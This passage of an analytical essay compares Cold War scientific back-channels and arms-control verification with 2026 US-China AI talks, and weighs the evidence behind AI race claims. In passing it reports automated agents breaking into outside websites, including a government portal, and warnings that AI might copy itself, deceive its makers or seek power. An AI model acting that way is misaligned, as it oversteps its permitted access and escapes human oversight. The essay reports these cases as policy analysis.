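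The new stations showed that the ground around the test site was quiet and carried high-frequency waves efficiently, so instruments inside the country could detect quite small explosions. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its military made the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests. In September the two teams calibrated the stations with chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons, which were a useful substitute but much smaller than the nuclear tests.

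The two governments then measured yields directly. In 1988 each exploded a bomb at its own site while specialists from the other country recorded how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried nearby, which depended on the size of the blast. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded the same year that Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Both countries ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990, with new provisions for verification.

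The private project also produced evidence that the Soviet Union was willing to be inspected. Many American officials had long believed that Moscow would never allow foreign monitors near its most secret sites, but it allowed them in this case. There was other evidence too, since in September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspection of large military exercises in Europe. But inviting monitors is better evidence than giving an assurance, because the host gives up some secrecy, which a government determined to cheat would be less likely to do.

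### A radar and a warhead

In 1983 American satellites discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only at its borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide defensive missiles. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In September 1987 Velikhov arranged for three American congressmen to visit it with Cochran and other specialists.

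The visitors walked through unfinished buildings, took photographs and saw no sign that the station had been strengthened to survive a nuclear attack. They concluded that it was very unlikely to be meant for directing a battle against incoming missiles. Direct observation supported this finding about capability, but for the station's purpose the visitors relied mainly on their hosts' explanation, which was false. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. It was an early-warning radar built where the treaty forbade it, apparently because a permitted site in the far north would have cost more.

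Shevardnadze also said that the leadership itself had taken years to learn the whole truth. If so, a senior Soviet guest could have repeated the official explanation in good faith. Testimony can be wrong even without vetting, flattery or deceit, because the speaker's own government may have misled him.

In July 1989 the same partnership took detectors aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea off Yalta that carried a nuclear-armed cruise missile. An American instrument placed on the launch tube detected gamma rays at the energies characteristic of plutonium and uranium-235. Soviet scientists flying past in a helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead from tens of metres away.

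American officials had argued that a limit on nuclear cruise missiles at sea was impossible to verify, but the experiment showed that inspectors standing beside a launcher could tell whether it held an unshielded warhead. Harder problems remained, because a navy could shield a warhead or store it elsewhere, and a test on one cooperative ship could not show what other ships carried. In 1991 President Bush removed most nuclear weapons from American surface ships without any agreed inspections, so the experiment's effect on policy was small at best.

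| Contact | What the other side obtained | Type of evidence | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and Doty meetings, 1960s | Arguments against missile defence, statements about aims | Reasoning and testimony | Whether leaders agreed |
| Seismic stations, 1986–87 | Recordings near the Soviet test site | Measurement | Yields of the nuclear tests themselves |
| Krasnoyarsk visit, 1987 | Sight of the buildings, an official explanation | Observation and testimony | The radar's purpose |
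| Black Sea experiment, 1989 | Radiation from one warhead | Measurement | Numbers, shielding, hidden weapons |

### Vetted guests and agreeable company

Critics pointed out early that Soviet scientists needed official approval to travel and usually defended official positions at meetings. In 1961 the staff of a Senate subcommittee on internal security published a study that treated Pugwash as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda.

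Evangelista argues that in a centralised state outsiders have great difficulty reaching the leadership, but a leader they persuade can change policy quickly. In the United States, almost anybody can reach a congressman but then needs a coalition to get anything done. On this account, a trusted Soviet participant could therefore carry messages to his government effectively but was a poor source on its intentions. Velikhov could arrange seismometers and a tour of a secret radar because he was close to Gorbachev.

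That answer does not solve the problem for someone in Washington trying to learn what Moscow wanted. By the same reasoning that applies to a hand-picked panel, a vetted guest's reassurance should have changed an American listener's mind very little. A guest who disagreed with his government's position deserved more attention, though he might have been speaking only for himself.

Organisers also bias the selection of participants. They want discussions that work, so they invite people who listen well and invite them again if the meeting goes smoothly. People who think the other side is irredeemable tend to stay away. A participant may then assume that the people they met are typical of the other country, and come home believing that the rival government is more reasonable than it is.

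It is hard to know how often unofficial talks work, partly because the confidentiality that lets people speak freely also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Organisers rarely ask participants to write down their beliefs before and after a meeting, which would at least show whether those beliefs had changed. Evangelista could draw on Soviet archives as well as interviews, but many of his witnesses had taken part in the contacts and had reason to remember them as important. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND study of unofficial talks in the Middle East and South Asia, the political scientist Dalia Dassa Kaye found it much easier to change the outlook of a small group of participants than to change policy.

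### American and Chinese experts on AI

Unofficial contact on AI between Americans and Chinese began before their governments held talks on it. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and have worked on shared definitions of technical terms. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of the North American AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023.

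The best-known scientific channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which met four times between October 2023 and July 2025. Its participants have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, China's most decorated computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction or deceive its makers. In Shanghai in 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

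These statements correct the crude belief that no serious Chinese scientist worries about losing control of AI. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese policy, because people in either country who accept an invitation to a meeting on AI safety are likely to be concerned about it. The published results have been statements, so these dialogues are closer to the early Pugwash conferences than to the stations in Kazakhstan.

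American and Chinese officials held their own talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and they issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Participants in unofficial talks had discussed this idea earlier, so it is plausible that those talks had some influence. But the United States had adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022, so only China's public agreement was new, and nobody has shown what persuaded Beijing.

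### The channel announced in September 2026

The two governments began again under President Trump, who agreed with Xi to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during his visit to Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). An assessment from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called long-term cooperation on AI promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum hosted at Stanford, stressed that the promise of the new channels was uncertain.

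The US and China held the first round of talks in September, as part of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Their officials had, however, discussed AI in Geneva two years before. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

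The leaders' public remarks that week showed that the two sides could still badly misread each other. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi, standing next to him, said AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that each version suited its speaker. Beijing could present itself as the responsible power, and Trump could claim Chinese support for doing nothing.

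On 25 September the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the administration's preferred term for AI, and told reporters that it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said that September had been too rushed for detail and that the specific questions would wait for the next round. He was speaking to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), listed what the two sides could work on:

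- a common scale for grading risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not
- a place for other countries in the discussion

Bessent described a similar purpose on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

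### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed a human should be involved in any decision to begin a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding did not appear in any written statement. China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, noted that Washington had not explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needs approval, a machine could still choose every target.

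Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details about their contents or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

All of this was separate from the promised dialogue, which the two governments had set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue takes the stage"). Three days before, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described it as due that month. In it, Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system. In early December, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, the South China Morning Post called the status of both the dialogue and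 the incident channel unclear. The Post also said that Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who had led the September round with him, did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

By early December there was therefore no public confirmation that the exchange had happened and no published account of what it covered. The two governments may have met quietly or by video, since UDN reported that they had done both while preparing. They may also have missed the date.

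### What an incident channel could establish

OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its automated agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents entered a Chinese power network, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had ordered an attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reported that Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought a hotline would help in such a case. It also quoted the investor Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer the hotline on each side.

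A quick message could prevent a rash response, but it wouldn't prove that the attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The message would be more convincing if it came with records that the other side could compare with its own, such as the times and addresses of the intrusions. It would also be more convincing if it came before the victim had noticed anything, because an attacker has little reason to report an operation that nobody has detected.

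At a Hong Kong forum reported in early December, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, proposed that China and the United States agree on definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones each must report. Other Chinese speakers rejected American executives' calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI, but they also saw room for cooperation on safety. These remarks count against the belief that China would refuse every arrangement, but the speakers were senior experts, not the officials who would have to comply.

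### Has anyone changed their mind?

Trump's language changed the most. In September he spoke of leaving AI where it was, and in November of joint guardrails. The talks may have contributed, but there are other possible causes. According to a National Public Radio report carried by KJZZ, growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace his cyber director. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Any of these could have changed his position even if Xi had said nothing. The change was also in what he wanted to do about AI, and it isn't clear that his beliefs about China changed.

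The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent, who had done most of the negotiating, announced the military understanding but still argued that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. If Chan is right, this belief helped to produce the talks, and a report that China had caught up might end them.

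The closest thing to direct evidence is Yuyuan Tantian's conversations with people on both sides, including leading participants in the unofficial dialogues. It reported that the prospects for cooperation looked better than they had some months earlier. But these people had chosen to work on cooperation, and they were talking to an outlet close to one of the two governments a week after their leaders had announced a deal. They had good reason to be more hopeful, and their answers concern the prospects for talks more than either country's plans for AI.

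## What do AI race arguments claim, and what is known about each claim?

If Kyle Chan is right, President Trump agreed to talk to China about AI because he was confident that the United States was ahead. Many American executives and officials argue instead that the lead is small and that their country must go faster to keep it. Their argument usually has four parts:

1. China is close behind, or catching up.
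2. China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work.
3. China would not slow down if the United States did.
4. Whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. China could be close behind without aiming at AGI, or it could be racing towards AGI and still accept a joint pause. The case for taking more risks to win needs something like all four claims, but most of the published evidence concerns the first, which is the easiest to measure. The table shows how much of each claim outsiders could check in late 2026.

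| Claim | Measurable now | Measurable with access to companies or governments | Only arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is close behind | Released models | Unreleased models, copying of American models | How the lag will change |
| China is racing to AGI | Published plans, speeches and products | Chips, spending and internal projects | What its leaders ultimately want |
| China would not slow | Public replies to calls for a slowdown | Any plans officials have made for one | What China would do if America stopped |
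| Being first is decisive | How soon others match a released model | How much AI speeds up AI research | Whether a lead would bring lasting power |

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single index. It found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every leading model was American and Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap for that year so far at 4 months.

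The later figure of four months compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but so are some American ones, so the seven-month gap did not necessarily shrink to four. Epoch's earlier average for open models was three months, which means the gap between open and closed models had grown slightly.

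The result also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Because its scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. Its generous rule was that an open model had caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose from four months to six. For instance, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the plausible range for Kimi ran from 148 to 159, so it may have been as good as the Google model or better.

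American officials arrived at a longer lag. The US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, on nine tests in five fields. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind. The office used a method from exam design, which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

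P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each additional 200 points on the office's published scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

In DeepSeek's own published results, its model matched American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek and the government had used different tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems in the government's evaluation, DeepSeek got 96 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 95. On the government's own private programming test, DeepSeek got 44 per cent and Opus got 60. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, but not towards a test they have never seen. According to The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security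 news site, DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released the model, which is larger than its own results suggested.

Chinese commentators have reason to question the American tests. The office belongs to NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. When the office evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. The official Chinese newspaper People's Daily objected to the word "adversary" and argued that the evaluation served American export controls.

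A minister's announcement that an office under him has confirmed his policy warrants caution. As precautions in 2026, though, the office fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check for mistakes. Fixing the list prevented it from dropping tests that DeepSeek did well on, but it could still have chosen tests on which it expected American models to do better.

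Independent work supports the government's preference for private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. It also warned that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, compared developers' reported scores with independent ones and found that the developers' scores were about five points too high on average, with similar inflation in both countries.

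The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched American models four months older on short tasks and a model nearly seven months older on longer simulated attacks. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. But in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking, so the narrowing may not have lasted. AISI had cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

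| Measured by | Comparison | Lag | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–25 | 7 months on average | Leaves out 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Probably too short, because it relies on public tests |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, April 2026 | 8 months | Depends on the choice of tests |
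| AISI | Open models on hacking, to June 2026 | 4–7 months | Slightly too long, because testers did not tune the open models |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Covers one field |

Most of these figures fall between four and eight months, and they differ on whether the lag is shrinking. A lag in months also does not measure how far ahead the leader is now. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

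After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some people quickly drew conclusions that the measurements did not yet support. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best American models in one ranking of website programming. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 19 on which Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strongest models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that "China has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

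A week after the release, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of the model's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, which the best American models did about 20 times. The institutes ran few tests and called their results preliminary. By September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on a general ranking as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Fedasiuk was roughly right about general tests in the week he wrote, but that doesn't justify an unqualified "caught up".

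All these measurements leave out unreleased models. Epoch warns that American companies sometimes hold back their most capable systems, which would make the true gap wider than it measured. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models that outsiders cannot see, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. Intelligence agencies might have better information, but they would have to judge secret capabilities from indirect evidence, as they once did with Soviet missile guidance.

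### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Companies throughout the industry use it on their own models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission, calling their activities "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to its Claude models.

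Beijing rejected the claims as unfounded and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, told the Associated Press that the claims were "still contested allegations". Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so it has a reason to make the accusation even on weak evidence. It should also have records of who used its models, and an independent examiner could inspect those records.

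If the accusations are true, the lag doesn't reliably show what Chinese companies could do alone. A company that learns from American models can stay a few months behind cheaply, but it may struggle to overtake them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised copying as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results. Copying is plausible, but a model could also be strong on general tests and weak at hacking because its developers cared more about general tests.

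### Is China trying to build AGI?

In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the American intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. This does not settle whether China wants to build a machine that surpasses people at everything, because a country can want to lead in AI without having that goal.

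The 2030 target comes from a plan that China's government published in 2017. Lovely pointed out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the plan set a goal of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. That is about $190 billion in 2024 dollars, and one forecast put the world market in 2030 at $827 billion. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would probably have set a larger target. But few people anywhere expected AGI that soon in 2017, so the plan is better evidence of China's aims then than of its aims now.

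In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended, as its top priority, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages that urged America to build it. He concluded that the commission had not shown that China was racing, which left open whether it was. Like Team B, the commission had evidence of a rival's ambition but claimed a more specific and alarming ambition than the evidence showed.

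More evidence has appeared since, mostly about companies. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years building AI systems that can improve themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). Tang also promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. His remarks to staff are better evidence than an advertisement, although a founder has reason to inspire his employees and impress investors. Z.ai and other Chinese companies have said that their goal is AGI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and is by far the largest model that anyone has released for download.

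The Chinese government's own aims are harder to determine. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. When Anthropic announced Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.ai said it had done so, though by Epoch's measure its model was still months behind on hacking. Beijing's reaction shows that it wants to match particular American capabilities it considers dangerous, which it could want whether or not it was trying to build AGI.

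Some scholars think the word "race" hides a difference between the two countries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", including making models cheaper and deploying them quickly. It attributes this to limits on the industry and the government's policy focus. The British institute's tests support the point about cost, since a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek did less well.

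Chinese companies also seem to have used much less computing power. Epoch estimated that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, though it marked that figure as speculative. Its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released five months later, was 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. Moonshot may have preferred efficiency to scale, or it may have wanted to train a larger model but lacked the chips, since American export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. The evidence does little to show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a country that lacks chips will scale up when it gets them, while one that prefers efficiency may not.

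Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and China's internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and compete with humanity for control. Both statements are evidence that senior officials have heard of the danger. They do not show that China would give up AGI, since American developers have issued similar warnings while trying to build it.

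### Would China slow down if the United States did?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls of this kind as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War effort to hold back a rival. Some engineers at Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed remote, since they still trailed the Americans by months or more. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because they are further ahead.

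This is evidence that China would not slow down now, alone, at an American's request, but it is weaker evidence about a joint slowdown. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world, and that America should keep restricting China's access to chips. A Chinese official who favoured a mutual pause would still have had good reason to reject a proposal that would leave China behind. Washington was not offering to stop either. In the same week, Trump wrote that America was leading China "and will continue to do so".

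Chinese officials can use remarks like Trump's to argue that America would never slow down either. Neither government then finds out whether the other would have accepted an agreement. The pessimists have some historical support, since the United States declined to join the Soviet pause in nuclear testing that began in 1985.

The effect of a slowdown depends partly on how far China lags behind America. Suppose China keeps moving at the speed both countries have kept so far, while America works at half speed for a year. America would lose six months of its lead. It would still be two months ahead if the lag is eight months, the US government's figure, but two months behind if it is four months, Epoch's figure. A complete stop for three months would leave America ahead on either figure. The claim that China would not slow down is therefore not enough to rule out a short pause, even if it is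 true.

These calculations assume that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese companies have been copying American models, an American pause would slow them too, even if Beijing did not want to slow down. So people who think China's success depends on copying should worry less about a pause than people who think China could do as well alone. American officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying and also argue against slowing down rarely acknowledge this.

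### Would the first country to build AGI gain a decisive advantage?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The idea became popular among American officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Officials combined it with the belief that AGI would come soon and suddenly. In 2024 Amodei described a strategy in which a group of democracies would build advanced AI quickly, limit their rivals' access to chips, and then offer those rivals a share of the benefits in return for democratic reform.

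The argument is strongest if AI can speed up its own development. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when it builds a system that makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have done 70 months of research at the old pace. If the system makes research only one and a half times faster, the leader will have done ten and a half months of it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the size of the speedup, which outsiders cannot measure because the relevant evidence is inside the companies. The rival would also speed up once it reached the same point, so the leader would have seven months to do something lasting with its lead.

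Critics doubt that anyone could do this with a lead of a few months. The Cipher Brief argues that such a lead means almost nothing militarily, since armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former American defence official, told the site that once models are "good enough", speed of deployment and access to operational data matter more than model quality. Their argument is convincing for the AI of 2026, but it would be weaker for a system that could itself do much of the work of adapting an army's software and equipment, which is what believers in a decisive advantage have in mind.

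The nearest historical parallel also favours the critics. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not let it dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948. But the strongest part of the argument for AI is that AI could help its owner design better AI, and the parallel is weakest there because a bomb could not help design better bombs.

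Developing a powerful AI system first would also not protect a country from those who develop one later. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Anyone can download that model, and its developers cannot withdraw it.

The fourth claim also assumes that the winner would control the system it had built. The Chinese regulator's warning about AI competing with humanity for control applies to the first such system, whichever country builds it. A country that drops safety precautions to get there sooner is less likely to control the system, so the claim supports rushing less than its advocates think.

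### Who promotes the race story, and who denies it?

Many of the people who warn loudest about China would profit from the policies they recommend. Transformer traces the warnings to 2017, when China's AI plan alarmed American technology and defence circles. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restrictions on American innovation would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. During this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one for $249 million. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then founded an investment fund that grew to more than $1.5 billion and bet mainly on energy companies, chips and data centres.

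Supporters have used the same story about an AI race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify restrictions on chip exports. Transformer reports that officials under Trump used it to justify a sharp change of direction, and the investor Marc Andreessen had already used it to argue against safety regulation. When a claim about a rival supports whatever its advocates already wanted, it probably did little to shape their opinion.

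None of this shows that the story is false. The Army officers in Sherman Kent's time mostly believed in the doctrine that favoured their service, and Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are sincere. Some of the Biden officials who designed the chip controls had spent years studying catastrophic risks and had no obvious financial stake. But the advocates' interests are a reason to ask for evidence from other sources.

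Chinese state media say that American institutions invented the Chinese threat. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) cited an investigation by the American magazine Wired, which reported that a group called Build American AI had offered people with large social media followings about $5,000 a video to praise American AI and warn of the Chinese threat. The group had links to a political fund that took money from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Some of the video makers did not disclose who had paid them. People's Daily also called the American intelligence assessment "hysterical" and part of the same campaign.

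Anyone can check Wired's findings without trusting the Communist Party's newspaper. But the newspaper's conclusion and the foreign ministry's talk of "fearmongering" deserve little weight, because Beijing wants an end to chip controls and would call the threat exaggerated whether or not China was racing.

American sceptics have interests too, though they are less visible. Campaigners who want AI development to slow need China to be willing to slow as well. Chip manufacturers can sell more if Washington worries less about China. Scholars and officials who work on cooperation have built careers on the belief that it is possible. Transformer disclosed that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had also paid for two of the research institutes that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race, so it is hard to guess which way the funder's influence would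 push.

The risk of underrating China is real. Axios reported that before the release of Kimi K3, American policymakers and executives "took comfort" in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, and that the release shocked them. The estimates were not badly wrong, since the government's figure in April was eight months and Kimi K3 later proved weak at hacking. But people who find an estimate comforting have little reason to ask how uncertain it is or how quickly it could change.

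People could make a similar mistake about China's aims. American estimators in the 1960s forecast too few Soviet missiles partly because they could not see why Moscow would want more than it needed to deter an attack. Someone who is sure that China cares only about cheap and useful AI could dismiss Z.ai's plan for self-improving systems for the same reason. The plan may fail, or Beijing may stop it, but it is evidence that a sceptic should have to explain.

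## Which devices could fairly test which AI race claims?

Every few months, independent testers measure how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. Other claims about the AI race get much less scrutiny. Governments have been testing similar beliefs about other adversaries since 1976, often badly, and their mistakes suggest how to design better tests.

### What makes a test fair

The organisers need to settle the question, including a date or a number, before anyone looks at the evidence. The Rumsfeld commission gave Iran five years from a decision that Iran might or might not have taken, so no delay could prove the forecast wrong. "China is catching up" has the same fault. A testable claim would be that on 1 July 2027 the best Chinese model will trail the best American one by less than four months on a named set of tests.

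A panel's mandate must allow for error in either direction. Team B's task was to find out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were worse than estimated. A panel told to find out whether Washington underrates China, or to expose hype about China, would repeat that mistake. A neutral mandate would be to find out how wrong the current estimate is and in which direction.

Panel members should span the range of opinion and believe what they argue, because in Charlan Nemeth's experiments appointed critics stimulated less thought than sincere ones. Richard Garwin's signature on the Rumsfeld report carried weight because he was a critic of missile defence. A panel on Chinese AI would need people who designed the chip controls, people who want to lift them, engineers who have trained large models, and specialists who read Chinese companies' papers in the original.

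Everyone on the panel should see the same evidence, including anything classified. That isn't enough, since the intelligence agencies and Team B worked from the same evidence and both overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Some members should also have relevant knowledge from outside that evidence.

The people whose judgement is in question need a right of reply. In 2002 the White House heard the Pentagon staff's criticism of the CIA without the CIA's answer. Analysts should see criticism of their estimate before other readers do, and their answer should appear in the same document. An agency should also send its best people to argue its case, which the intelligence agencies failed to do in 1976.

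Both sides should state their conclusions as probabilities, and someone else should score them later. The officials Jeffrey Friedman studied were overconfident, while Canada's intelligence analysts were too cautious, so readers need to know a forecaster's record to correct for such habits.

Finally, the sponsor should not gain from a particular answer. PFIAB already thought the estimates were deficient when it helped to choose Team B. This condition is hard to meet for AI because nearly everyone with the money and expertise to run a test has a stake in the result. It is more realistic for opponents to fund a test together than to find a neutral sponsor. The Gates panel also shows that the condition can be relaxed. The official responsible for the missile estimate chose the panel's chairman, but the panel gave reasons that outsiders could check.

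A test that fails one or two of these conditions may still contain useful facts, as Team B's report did about Soviet military spending. But its conclusion deserves much less trust if the mandate favoured one answer or the organisers never settled on the question.

### Matching the device to the claim

| Claim | Device | A question that could have a definite answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
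| China is close behind | Repeated independent tests | How many months behind is the best Chinese model on private tests this quarter? | Misses unreleased models |
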